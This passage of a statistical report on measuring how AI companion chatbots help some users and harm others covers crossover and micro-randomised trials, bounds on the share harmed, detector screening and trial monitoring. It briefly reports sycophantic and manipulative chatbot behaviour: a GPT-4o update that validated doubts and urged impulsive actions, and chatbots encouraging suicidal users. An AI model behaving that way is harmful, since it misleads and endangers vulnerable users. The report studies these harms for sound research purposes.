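| 95% interval in the reanalysis | 36–69% | 17–37% | 8–39% |

The published percentages probably understated the differences between teenagers, even though noise often exaggerates such differences. Beyens and colleagues calculated the percentages from estimates shrunk toward the mean, which had an SD of 0.27, while the model's estimate of the population SD was 0.42. The two analyses also used different cut-offs. The data therefore support the claim that the association varies between teenagers, but they are too noisy to identify which teenagers have a negative one.

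The more serious objection is that nobody randomised the teenagers' use. Suppose social media has no effect on two teenagers, but one scrolls on the bus home, relieved that school is over, and the other scrolls after arguments with her parents. Social media will seem to help the first and harm the second. Vuorre and colleagues point out that such differences in confounding could produce some of the apparent variation in effects.

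Valkenburg and colleagues had already answered earlier criticism of their approach. They argue that their newer models can separate real variation from noise, and they concede that their early method did this poorly, because letting effects vary almost always improves a model's fit. They also report that when a person completes fewer than 50 surveys, that person's effect is significant only if it is at least 0.20. The 63 teenagers had averaged 35 surveys each. Even in the larger study, few individual effects were significant.

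The differences between people also appeared when researchers used digital records instead of the teenagers' own reports of their use. Browsing was associated with lower well-being for 25% of those who felt envy while browsing, against 13% of those who didn't. These findings are reasonable evidence that the differences aren't pure noise. But use wasn't randomised, so the associations may also reflect circumstances such as a bus journey or an argument. More surveys would measure those associations more precisely without isolating the effect of browsing.

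#### Whether an individual effect lasts

*Changing or stable?* (Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues, 2024) estimated the effect of social media on the well-being of each of 297 teenagers twice, about six months apart. The teenagers' average well-being was fairly stable between the two rounds (r = 0.73), but the estimated effects were not (r = 0.11). Only 3% had a negative effect both times, and 51% changed category.

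Some of this instability is noise. If Iris and other users repeated their six-pair trials, the two sets of results would correlate at only 0.46 even if nobody's true effect had changed. A rough calculation from the number of surveys and the spread of the estimates suggests a similar figure for the teenagers, so noise alone probably doesn't explain their correlation of 0.11. The first COVID-19 lockdown fell between the rounds, and the researchers changed how they asked about use. Still, a result from one season may be a poor guide to how the same person will respond in the next.

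### Diaries and crossover trials of chatbot use

Several recent studies have followed chatbot users from day to day, but most lack a comparison. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), 19 people used an emotional-support agent called PAIR about four times a day for two weeks and reported how they felt. They started 29% of sessions in a low mood. People who feel unusually bad tend to feel better a little later whatever they do, so a rise in mood after those sessions wouldn't show that PAIR had helped.

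*PAIR* (2026), a paper on the same agent, acknowledges this problem and suggests comparing the agent with unguided journaling. The software also chose its approach according to the user's state rather than at random, so the researchers could not fairly compare one approach with another.

*Beyond Her* (2026) reports on 102 experienced companion users who chatted with role-play characters for seven days and then stopped for seven. Mood tended to rise during each day's chats. Depression scores fell over the first week in the two groups with higher starting scores, but regression to the mean would produce such a drop by itself.

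In one of those groups, depression rose again after people stopped. That could be a sign of withdrawal, but the group had only 10 members, and the reported test statistic (Z = 1.05) implies a p-value of about 0.29 rather than the published 0.04. Everyone also switched only once, and in the same order. Iris's design would have several switches in random order, so that an unrelated bad week couldn't be mistaken for an effect of stopping.

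*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026) randomised the order in which students in Singapore talked to ChatGPT as a friend and kept a journal. The students were asked to spend at least five minutes an evening on one activity for five days, then switched to the other after a two-day washout. Among the 52 who completed both, loneliness did not differ significantly between the conditions. Self-esteem was slightly lower after the chatbot (2.63 against 2.72 on a four-point scale, p = 0.045), but this was the only significant difference among ten exploratory outcomes and could easily be due to chance.

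Each student went through each condition once and answered one survey at the end. Ho and colleagues could therefore estimate an average effect but not how much the effect varied between students. If a student was lonelier after the chatbot week, the chatbot might have been responsible, or the student might just have had a bad week. Repeating the switch between conditions three or four times with the same students would have let the researchers begin to distinguish these explanations.

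### Randomising single messages

In a micro-randomised trial, researchers randomise far more often, to find out when an intervention helps as well as whom it helps. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) explains how researchers use the design to develop support that adapts to a person's circumstances, sometimes many times a day. At each decision point, such as when someone has been chatting for half an hour, software randomly decides whether to deliver the intervention, and the researchers measure an outcome soon afterwards. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) defines the excursion effect as the expected difference in that outcome between delivering and withholding the intervention at that moment, given the person's recent history.

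Suppose a coin toss determines, each evening for 30 days, whether a companion chatbot suggests that a user get in touch with a friend. With 200 users, that makes 6,000 tosses. The outcome is whether the user contacts anyone in the next two hours.

| | With the suggestion | Without | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 9 p.m. | 24% | 16% | +8 points |
| After midnight | 5% | 5% | 0 |

The developer would learn that the suggestion works in the early evening but not after midnight. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) explains that the effect in a given context shows whether to deliver the intervention there more or less often than the trial did. The estimate depends on how often the trial delivered it, because users who see the suggestion every other evening may have begun to ignore it, and it might work better if shown less often.

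Time spent chatting can also serve as a moderator here, unlike in Fang and colleagues' trial, because the time a user has already spent chatting that evening comes before the next coin toss. Researchers can validly test whether the suggestion works better after two hours of chatting than after ten minutes, but they can't conclude that the two hours caused the difference.

A trial can also mark people as unavailable at certain moments and not randomise them then. A companion trial would need this rule for anyone who mentions suicide, because they should always get help. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) applies micro-randomisation to software for practising therapeutic skills, but it estimates only average effects, not how they vary with context.

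A micro-randomised trial can miss slow effects because it measures the outcome soon after each randomisation. A suggestion that irritates someone tonight might lead to a friendship months later, and an affectionate message that cheers them up might, over time, make the companion harder to give up.

### What switching back and forth can't measure

Alternating conditions works best when the effect appears quickly and disappears when the condition ends. Attachment may develop slowly and persist. If Iris has lost three friends because of two years with a companion, she lacks them in both the plainer and the ordinary weeks, so comparing the weeks won't show the loss. A longer washout wouldn't help unless it gave her enough time to make new friends.

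The switch itself can also cause distress. Suppose the ordinary setting adds 4 points to Iris's loneliness, but she misses her companion's usual manner so much that the plainer weeks add 5. The trial would show the ordinary setting making her 1 point less lonely, and she might conclude that it was good for her. Ignoring the first days of each week helps only if the distress passes quickly. Longer periods give it more time to fade but leave fewer pairs.

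Iris would know which setting she was using because she would notice if the companion stopped saying it missed her. If she expects the affectionate version to be bad for her, she may rate the weeks she uses it as lonelier. The investigator could add outcomes that depend less on her expectations, such as how many calls she made or how many evenings she spent with other people. Those could still change if she tried harder to see friends in weeks when she expected to feel alone.

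N-of-1 trials can't measure rare, severe harm. They need an outcome that can come and go several times, and it would be unethical to expose a person to repeated crises to measure the average difference. A series of trials wouldn't find many cases either. If a companion caused a crisis in one user in 1,000 each year, a series of 200 people, each in a 12-week trial, would have about a 5% chance of including even one case, and the investigator would probably have excluded the people most at risk before randomization.

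## Working out what share of users is harmed

If a companion raises the share of lonely people by 5 percentage points, it may have harmed 5% of users. It may also have harmed far more while making others less lonely, leaving a net rise of 5 points. A trial can give the lowest and highest possible share harmed, but not the exact share.

### Bounds for a yes-or-no outcome

Suppose 30% of people in a trial are lonely after a month with the companion and 25% after a month without it. Let q be the number of people out of every 100 who would be lonely either way.

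| | Lonely without | Not lonely without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely with | q | 30 − q (harmed) | 30 |
| Not lonely with | 25 − q (helped) | 45 + q | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The trial measures the totals but not q, which can be anything from 0 to 25. If q is 25, the companion harmed 5 people and helped nobody. If q is 0, it harmed 30 and helped 25. So the share harmed is between 5% and 30%, and the share helped is between 0% and 25%. For every value of q, the share harmed is 5 points larger than the share helped, because that difference is the average effect.

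These limits assume that the trial measured both rates exactly. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 5-point difference runs from about 1 to 9 points, so a cautious investigator would claim only that the companion harmed at least 1% of users. The calculation also counts people as harmed only if they would be lonely with the companion but not without it. It misses those who would be lonely either way but are much lonelier with the companion.

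### How traits narrow the range

Now suppose the investigator can split the same users into two equal halves by a trait measured beforehand, and repeats the calculation in each.

| | Lonely with | Lonely without | Share harmed | Share helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 50% | 30% | 20–50% | 0–30% |
| Second half | 10% | 20% | 0–10% | 10–20% |
| Everyone | 30% | 25% | 10–30% | 5–25% |

The companion must have harmed at least 10% of all users, twice the earlier minimum, and helped at least 5%. The conditional average effect still doesn't determine the share harmed within either half. In the second half, the companion reduces loneliness by 10 points on average, but it could have harmed up to 10% of the users in that half.

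The maximum stays at 30% unless a trait picks out a group whose rates of loneliness with and without the companion add up to more than 100%. For example, if half of users had rates of 58% with the companion and 48% without it, and the other half had a rate of 2% either way, the companion could have harmed at most 27% of users.

*Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* credits Gary Gadbury and colleagues (2004) with the bounds that don't use traits. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) worked out the tightest possible bounds when traits are available and proved that data can determine the exact share harmed only in extreme cases. For example, if nobody in a group would be lonely without the companion, then the companion harmed everyone in the group who is lonely with it.

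Kallus applied the method to a French trial of help for unemployed people, where the outcome was finding work within six months. Switching from private to public job counselling had a slightly positive average effect. The lowest possible share harmed by the switch was zero when calculated without people's traits, but above zero when traits were included, even after allowing for sampling error. The switch would therefore have kept some people out of work. The method can't identify which people, but Kallus suggests starting with the groups whose average effect is negative, because they account for the entire minimum share harmed.

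Using participants' traits to estimate the share harmed helps much more in some trials than in others. *Predicting the Distribution of Treatment Effects* (2024) estimates the share of people whose business profits fell because of access to small loans. Adding traits raised the minimum estimate of that share from 0.8% to 24.9% in Egypt, but only from 0.6% to 1.2% in Bosnia.

Small groups can also make the minimum share of users harmed look higher than zero when nobody was harmed. Suppose 2,000 people fall into 20 groups of 100, and a quarter are lonely whether or not they have the companion. Chance alone will make loneliness look higher with the companion in about half the groups. Adding up only those increases would suggest that the companion harmed at least 3.5% of users, even if it affected nobody. Kallus avoids this by choosing the groups with one part of the data and measuring the effect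 in another. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) shows that four groups are enough in principle. People are sorted by which of four results is most likely for them: lonely with the companion, not lonely with it, lonely without it or not lonely without it.

### Narrowing the range with assumptions

A range of 10% to 30% may be too wide to act on. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) narrows such ranges by assuming limits on the correlation between a person's two potential outcomes. In the example without traits, a correlation of zero would mean the companion harmed 22.5% of users, and a correlation of 0.5 would mean it harmed 12.6%. People who are lonely one month are usually lonely the next, so a negative correlation is implausible, and 22.5% is a more sensible maximum than 30%. Researchers can't use the trial to test a more exact assumption, because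 they never observe both outcomes for the same person.

A stronger assumption is that everyone keeps their rank, so the loneliest person with the companion would also be the loneliest without it. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) uses this assumption to estimate that about 90% of borrowers would gain from a compulsory repayment schedule. In the companion example, it would imply that 5% of users are harmed and nobody is helped. That is the lowest share harmed that the data allow, and it depends on assuming from the start that the companion doesn't help some people and harm others.

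Investigators can also learn more from the full loneliness score than from a single cut-off. Suppose the companion raises the share of people scoring 8 or 9 from 10% to 16%, but lowers the share scoring 5 or more from 60% to 52%. It must then have harmed at least 6% of people and helped at least 8%. Calculating these minimums requires no data on users' traits and no further assumptions. *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) gives the general formula for outcomes that, like this one, have a limited number of possible scores.

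### What the spread of scores can reveal

If a companion changed everyone's loneliness by the same amount, it would shift the scores without changing their spread. A difference in spread between the two groups of a randomised trial is therefore a sign that effects vary. Galanter, Carone and colleagues (2022), in *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed*, give limits on how much they vary. In standard deviations, with σ₁ for the scores with the companion and σ₀ for those without it:

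|σ₁ − σ₀| ≤ SD of individual effects ≤ σ₁ + σ₀

For the six users in the first section of this report, scores have an SD of 1.71 without the chatbot and 0.96 with it. By the formula, the SD of the individual effects must therefore lie between 0.75 and 2.67. The actual SD is 1.73. The chatbot narrowed the spread of scores because it mostly helped the lonelier users and harmed the least lonely ones.

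Finding the same spread of scores with and without a companion doesn't prove that it affects everyone equally. Suppose half of a group would score 4 without a companion and 6 with it, and the other half the reverse. The mean and the spread are the same in both conditions, although the companion harms half the group by 2 points. Galanter and colleagues point out that several research groups had made this mistake with antidepressants, treating similar variances as evidence that matching treatments to patients would gain little.

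Outcomes often vary less in treated groups than in control groups. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* compared 208 published trials and found that the variance of outcomes was about 11% lower in treated groups on average. This may be because treatments help the sickest patients most, but there are also more mundane explanations. *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression* notes that the spread of scores on a depression scale changes with their average. Loneliness scales have a similar problem, because if a chatbot makes people less lonely, more of them score near the minimum, which narrows the spread.

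*Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* notes that dropout can also change the spread of scores, and *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects Using Analysis and Meta-analysis* reports that participants who ignore their instructions can do the same. If half the people assigned to a chatbot never open it, it has no effect on them, and scores may spread out even though everyone who used it responded alike.

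The comparison also needs a large trial. Suppose individual effects are unrelated to how lonely people would otherwise be, and vary with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.3 on a scale where scores have an SD of 1. Scores in the chatbot group would then be only 4% more spread out than in the control group. A trial of about 12,000 people could probably detect that difference, but would probably miss the smaller one produced by effects with an SD of 0.2. Even a clear difference in spread wouldn't show what share of users is harmed, because a companion that helps everyone by different amounts also changes the spread.

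### Wanting the AI more while liking it less

Kirk and colleagues tried to count the people in their month-long trial who showed signs of becoming dependent. For each participant, they estimated a trend in "liking", based on daily ratings of how engaging and likeable the AI was, and a trend in "wanting", based on weekly ratings of sadness when the conversations ended. They then sorted people by the direction of the two trends.

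| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23.0% who wanted the AI more but liked it less (23.4% in the paper's first version) as showing signals of dependency. This figure measures how people changed during the month, so it isn't the share harmed, which depends on how they would have changed with a different AI or none.

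The researchers estimated the effect of the AI's behaviour by comparing the randomised groups. They report a number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed for one more person to be affected. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk. It was 23 for warmer models compared with colder ones, and 11 for warmer models with emotional topics compared with colder models with political topics. In the first version, these numbers were 20 and 12.

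A number needed to harm of 11 means a net increase of one case for every 11 people. It doesn't show how many people were harmed or which ones. The published odds ratio of 1.70 implies that about 27% of people in the warm, emotional condition had the dependency profile, against about 18% in the cold, political one. By the same reasoning as for the bounds above, the warm condition could have caused the profile in anywhere from 9% to 27% of people and prevented it in up to 18%. Among 11 people, it might have caused one case and prevented none, or caused three and prevented two.

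The estimates are also imprecise. The published p-values imply a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 33 for the combined condition. For warmth alone, the data are compatible with anything from almost no extra cases to one in every 12 people.

#### Whether the profile is a harm

The profile of rising wanting and falling liking depends only on the direction of each trend, so someone whose sadness rose by a fraction of a point counts as wanting the AI more. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. Wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%. If the two trends were unrelated, 28% would show both, but only 23% did.

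The extra cases with warm models may also have little to do with wanting, which rose only slightly faster with warmer models. Warm models lost some of their early appeal while cold ones gained some, and that alone would make "liking fell" true of more users of warm models.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that novelty fades and attachment deepens in healthy friendships too. They argue that AI companionship is different because people felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed, and because a month of conversations with warmer models did not measurably improve their emotional or social health. But the conversations did not measurably damage it either, and the researchers suggest that any harm comes mainly from AI use displacing healthier activities.

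There is other evidence against calling the profile an addiction. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots, which found that the studies did not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. AI use can also displace socialising without attachment. Zhao and colleagues found that people socialised more when they gave up AI, even though most had used it for practical tasks.

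The profile is therefore better treated as a warning sign than as a harm. To count the people harmed, researchers should compare randomised groups on outcomes that matter in themselves, such as lost sleep, less time with friends or repeated failed attempts to cut down on use.

### Rare, severe harm

Some of the gravest fears about companions concern suicide and other crises, and Kirk and colleagues note that the deaths of young users have led to lawsuits. Researchers can learn very little about such events from trials of ordinary size. If a companion doubled the rate of a crisis from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 over the length of a trial, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. They would also have to include the people most at risk, whom trials tend to exclude.

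A trial can record no crises even when the risk is substantial. If each of n people has a risk p, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the upper 95% limit on the rate. After zero events among 1,000 users, the rate could be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 people per million. This limit applies only to people like those in the trial, over a period as long as the trial.

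It also assumes that the researchers would have noticed an event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm, and warns that general quality-of-life scales can't replace a detailed check. A participant who stops answering surveys after a crisis looks the same in the data as one who stops out of boredom.

Case reports can show that a kind of harm is possible, and sometimes how it happens. A transcript may show that a chatbot encouraged a suicidal user or discouraged them from telling their family. That is reason enough to fix the behaviour, even if nobody can prove that the person would otherwise have lived. But case reports can't show how common the harm is, because many cases are never reported and publicity prompts reports of others. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that guidance for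 drug regulators advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how often side effects occur, and recommends the 3/n rule instead.

Companies' usage data provide the missing denominator, but a count of users in crisis doesn't show how many crises the companion caused. Suppose a companion has 10 million users, and people like them die by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year. About 1,000 users would die by suicide each year even if the companion had no effect, and some would have talked to it in their last days. If the companion caused 50 more deaths, the increase would be within the error of any estimate of the expected number. That number is hard to estimate because lonely and distressed people are more likely to use companions.

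A company can learn more by introducing a safety change to randomly chosen users first and comparing them with users who don't have it yet. With millions of users, it could detect differences that a much smaller trial would miss. But it could identify conversations about suicide in its logs more reliably than suicide attempts, and a user who stops using the app may have recovered, switched to another app or died.

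The bounds from the start of this section also apply to rare events, where they are narrow in absolute terms. If 3 in 10,000 people have a crisis when they use the companion and 2 in 10,000 have one when they don't, the companion causes a crisis in between 1 and 3 people in 10,000 and prevents one in up to 2. Even a companion that leaves the total number of crises unchanged could cause some and prevent others.

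## Deciding whether to treat users differently

A developer that learns its chatbot helps some users and harms others can give everyone a safer default, change the model's behaviour only for users it identifies as vulnerable, or let users choose for themselves.

OpenAI has tried all three approaches. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company changed ChatGPT's default model to encourage users who seem to rely on it emotionally to seek out other people. In August 2026 the company launched a separate mode for teenagers. It switches on when users say they are under 18 or the system estimates that they may be, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's first figures for teenage users. Adults can also choose a "trusted contact" for OpenAI to notify if the adult seems to need support.

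### When groups need different behaviour

Treating users differently is worthwhile only if the best chatbot behaviour differs between groups and the developer can tell the groups apart well enough. A trait can strongly predict loneliness and still be useless for deciding whom to treat differently. In a hypothetical trial, half the users are lonely at the start and 40% tend to ruminate. The developer randomly assigns users to an affectionate or a plainer version of the same chatbot and measures their loneliness a month later.

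| Group | Affectionate | Plainer | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely at the start | 7.0 | 6.7 | Plainer |
| Not lonely at the start | 4.0 | 3.9 | Plainer |
| Ruminates | 5.8 | 5.0 | Plainer |
| Doesn't ruminate | 5.3 | 5.5 | Affectionate |

Loneliness at the start predicts the outcome much more strongly than rumination does, but lonely and sociable users both do better with the plainer version, so the developer has no reason to ask who is lonely. Although rumination predicts the outcome only weakly, which version suits a person depends on how much they ruminate.

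The value of a policy is the average outcome if the developer applied it to all its users. Here a lower value is better.

| Policy | Average loneliness |
|---|---|
| Affectionate version for everyone | 5.50 |
| Plainer version for everyone | 5.30 |
| Plainer version for lonely users only | 5.35 |
| Plainer version for users who ruminate | 5.18 |
| The same, with a detector that is right about 70% of each group | 5.31 |

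If the affectionate version is the current default, targeting lonely users improves on it, lowering the average from 5.50 to 5.35. Giving everyone the plainer version would do better still and require no information about anyone. Targeting people who ruminate is the best policy if the developer can identify them perfectly, but with the 70% detector it is no better than giving everyone the plainer version.

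### The arithmetic of screening

Errors matter more when the vulnerable group is small. Suppose 1% of 1,000,000 users are at risk, and a detector flags 80% of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of the others alone (its specificity). It flags 8,000 of the 10,000 people at risk and misses 2,000. It also flags 49,500 of the other 990,000 users, so only about 14% of the people it flags are at risk.

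Let G be the average gain to a person correctly flagged and L the average loss to a person incorrectly flagged. Targeting does more good than harm if 8,000G exceeds 49,500L, so G must be more than about 6.2 times L.

The developer could instead make the more careful behaviour the default for everyone. That would reach the 2,000 people the detector missed, but it would impose the loss on another 940,500 who don't need the change, so it beats targeting only if G is more than about 470 times L. With this detector, the developer should leave the model unchanged if G/L is below 6.2, target if it is between 6.2 and 470, and change the default if it is above 470. If other users lose nothing from the careful behaviour, changing the default is always best.

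Some of the most valuable changes would probably burden other users very little. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports that when test conversations turned to suicidal thoughts, crisis-referral coverage was 5.4% for companion apps and 82.9% for general-purpose models. A companion app could close much of that gap by responding to what a user has just written, without first deciding who is vulnerable.

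A developer can also choose a response based on how likely a flag is to be right. If p is that probability, G is the benefit of acting on a correct flag, and L is the harm of acting on a wrong one, acting is worthwhile when p is greater than L/(G + L). For a gentle question about how someone is coping, G might be 50 times L, so the threshold would be about 2%. For withdrawing an affectionate manner that the user values, G might be only twice L, so the threshold would be about 33%. If a detector's flags are right 14% of the time, asking the question is worthwhile but withdrawing the affectionate manner is not.

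*SLIP & ETHICS* (2026) describes an emotional companion with graduated responses of this kind. Of 36 analyses of journal entries, 32 led to no intervention, four led to a soft one and none led to a hard one. The evaluation covered only 10 users, so it can't show how often the system would miss someone in trouble.

### How many users developers say are at risk

OpenAI's figures suggest that the groups showing the clearest warning signs each make up much less than 1% of users. In October 2025, the company estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people were in more than one group. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If the shares had not changed by then, each of the two 0.15% groups would have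 included about 1.35 million people.

At that prevalence a detector has to be extremely specific. The table assumes 80% sensitivity and 1,000,000 users.

| At risk | Specificity | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share right | Gain needed per right flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 80,000 | 45,000 | 64% | 0.6 × loss |
| 1% | 95% | 8,000 | 49,500 | 14% | 6.2 × loss |
| 1% | 99% | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% | 1.2 × loss |
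| 0.15% | 95% | 1,200 | 49,925 | 2% | 42 × loss |
| 0.15% | 99.9% | 1,200 | about 1,000 | 55% | 0.8 × loss |

The published shares are uncertain because they depend on a detector. If OpenAI's detector flagged 0.15% of users with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, two-thirds of the flags would be wrong and the true share would be about 0.06%. If it produced no false positives but flagged only half the people affected, the true share would be 0.30%. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false positives to find enough real cases, and that small differences in measurement can change these figures a lot.

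Anthropic's newer figures are rates per conversation, not per person. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs, values or actions, using about 1.5 million conversations that Anthropic collected over one week in December 2025. Users appeared vulnerable in 1 in 300 interactions and emotionally attached to the AI in 1 in 1,200, according to The Decoder. If everyone had 10 conversations a week and showed signs of vulnerability in at most one, a rate of 1 in 300 conversations would mean that 1 in 30 people showed them that week.

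The developer can use these signs to identify people who may be in trouble, but still needs a trial to learn which behaviour helps them. None of these figures is an estimate of the share of users harmed.

Less acute problems are more common but harder to recognise. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) found that mental health was the subject of 5.7% of conversations among people with more depressive symptoms and 3.1% among the rest. One such conversation is weak evidence that a user belongs to the first group. If that group makes up 20% of users, a randomly chosen conversation about mental health has only about a 31% chance of coming from it. The study also found that ChatGPT was generally no more sycophantic towards the more depressed group. The two groups differed mainly in how often they sought support, which is a reason to improve supportive conversations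 for everyone.

### Leaving the choice to users

Users know things about themselves that a software system can't detect, and if they choose a setting themselves, the developer doesn't have to label anyone. Linthicum reports that experts at the Stanford workshop disagreed about where protecting adults becomes paternalism. Letting users choose avoids much of that dispute, provided they can tell which version is good for them.

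Users can protect themselves by changing settings only if they notice the harm, which is doubtful for slow effects such as a gradual loss of contact with friends. People in crisis are also unlikely to go looking for a settings menu. Choices made in advance, such as naming a trusted contact, partly solve the problem for people in crisis. A safer default that users can change also protects people who never open the menu.

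To find out whether offering a choice helps, a developer should randomly offer it to some users and compare everyone who got the offer, whichever version they chose, with everyone who didn't.

### Estimating a policy's value from a trial

An ordinary randomised trial can show how well a tailored policy would have worked, even if nobody in the trial followed it. In the invented trial above, the coin toss gave about half the participants the version the rumination policy would have assigned them. Their average score estimates the policy's value, because chance alone decided which participants got the matching version.

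If some people had a higher chance of getting one version than others did, the investigator has to weight the scores. Write d(X) for the version that the policy assigns to someone with traits X, and T for the version the person got. For N participants the estimate is:

V(d) = (1/N) × the sum of Y / P(T = d(X) | X) over everyone whose T equals d(X)

A person who had a 25% chance of getting the matching version counts four times, once for themselves and three times for similar people who got a different version.

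Devising the policy and estimating its value on the same people tends to make it look better than it is. Suppose the two versions are equally good for everyone, and an investigator divides 2,000 participants into 20 groups of 100 and picks the version with the better average in each group. Luck alone would make this policy look about 0.08 SD better than giving everyone the affectionate version, which is nearly as large as the benefit Zhao and colleagues found from two weeks without AI. On new participants, the policy's average advantage would be zero. As with causal forests, the investigator has to set some people aside for the test, ideally including people who joined later, since both the model and its users change.

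### Limits on harm

A policy can help users on average and still be unacceptable because it harms some of them. One that lowers loneliness by 0.05 SD for 95% of users and raises it by 0.5 SD for the other 5% improves the average by about 0.02 SD. A developer could rule out such policies by requiring that loneliness not rise by more than, say, 0.1 SD in any group named in advance. Checking this requires a large trial. Even if the policy has no effect on a group, the trial needs about 3,100 people from that group for an 80% chance of ruling out an increase that large.

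There is also a good case for counting harms more heavily than gains. Users who are wrongly flagged didn't ask for different treatment and may never learn they are getting it. A slightly better mood for many users doesn't compensate one user for a crisis, and some harms are irreversible. If the developer counts each loss double, the gain per correct flag in the screening example has to exceed 12.4 times the loss per incorrect one.

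The objection to weighting harm heavily is that it protects whatever the model does now, because nearly every change makes someone worse off. Keeping the current version is also harmful if it is driving people away from their friends. The developer can reduce this bias by comparing both versions with the same alternative, such as not using the chatbot, instead of treating the old version as harmless. It can apply the weights only to groups, because a trial can't show which individuals were harmed. The size of the weight is a moral judgement, and the developer should publish the weight before seeing the results.

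### A trial of the tailored policy itself

Estimates from an earlier trial can't show how people will react to the policy. Users who notice that the model responds more guardedly when they mention loneliness may stop mentioning it. So the developer needs to test the whole policy, including the detector and its mistakes.

The most efficient design runs the detector silently on everyone and randomly assigns only the flagged users to the tailored behaviour or the usual one. In the screening example, the average effect among flagged users is 0.14G − 0.86L, which is positive exactly when G exceeds 6.2 times L. The developer can therefore use the trial to decide whether to treat flagged users differently without working out which flags were right.

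Randomising only flagged users also requires far fewer people. If the tailored behaviour improves outcomes by 0.1 SD on average among flagged users, about 3,100 of them are enough, and the developer would screen roughly 55,000 users to find them. Randomising all users would require about 950,000 people, because the policy changes nothing for the 94% whom the detector doesn't flag, which dilutes the average effect to less than 0.006 SD.

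#### Outcomes other than engagement or approval

Returning to a chatbot isn't evidence of benefiting from it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI chose a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 because users in randomised tests came back to it more often, and released it despite staff warnings that it was sycophantic. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and acknowledged that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

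OpenAI found that nearly half of teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or ended the chat within five minutes, 凤凰网 reports. That doesn't show that they benefited, and some would have stopped anyway. Randomly withholding the reminder from some teenagers would show how many, and a later survey could show whether those who stopped because of the reminder slept longer or just opened another app.

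Much of the published evidence on safety changes concerns the model's replies. In 2025, OpenAI estimated that its update had cut undesired responses by 65% to 80%, though the clinicians who rated responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short safety notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In suicide and self-harm tests across separate conversations, the notes improved safe responses by 39%. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes. These checks are useful before a trial, but they don't measure whether users were less lonely or safer a month later. The trial should record those outcomes, including for people who have stopped using the product.

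#### Monitoring subgroups

MIT Media Lab warns that a small group accounts for much of the emotional use of ChatGPT, so the effects of that use may not appear in platform-wide trends. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, but a small share (under 2%) chat for more than three hours at a stretch. Before the trial, the developer should name the groups to watch, such as teenagers, people with long histories of emotional use and people whom the detector flags on weak evidence.

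Someone also has to check that the policy works as described. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teenage mode launched, and that some protections had become worse. The testers received no alerts when they discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with linked parents. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate after parents link an account, and that most of the tests had probably ended by then. Common Sense Media, which runs the institute, said that some accounts had been linked for long enough. If alerts don't arrive, a trial that finds no benefit can't show whether alerts would help.

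#### Rules for stopping early

Checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a developer makes five evenly spaced checks and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, that chance is about 14%. Statisticians deal with this by setting stricter thresholds for early checks. An independent committee should apply the rules, because the developer has a commercial interest in the outcome.

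It should take less evidence to stop a trial for harm than to declare success. For rare events, the committee overseeing the trial may have to rely on a simple count. If the two groups are equal in size and the policy makes no difference, the chance that at least nine of the first ten crises occur in the tailored group is about 1%. A committee that sees such a split should pause the trial and read the cases without waiting for a precise estimate.

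### The harm a change can do

Changing a companion can hurt people who are attached to it, even if the new version is better for them in the long run. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 on which companies altered or withdrew an AI that people used for companionship. Half of these disruptions were for safety or to comply with laws and other outside rules. They included Character.AI's limits on romantic chat for teenagers and ChatGPT's practice of sending distressed users to a different model.

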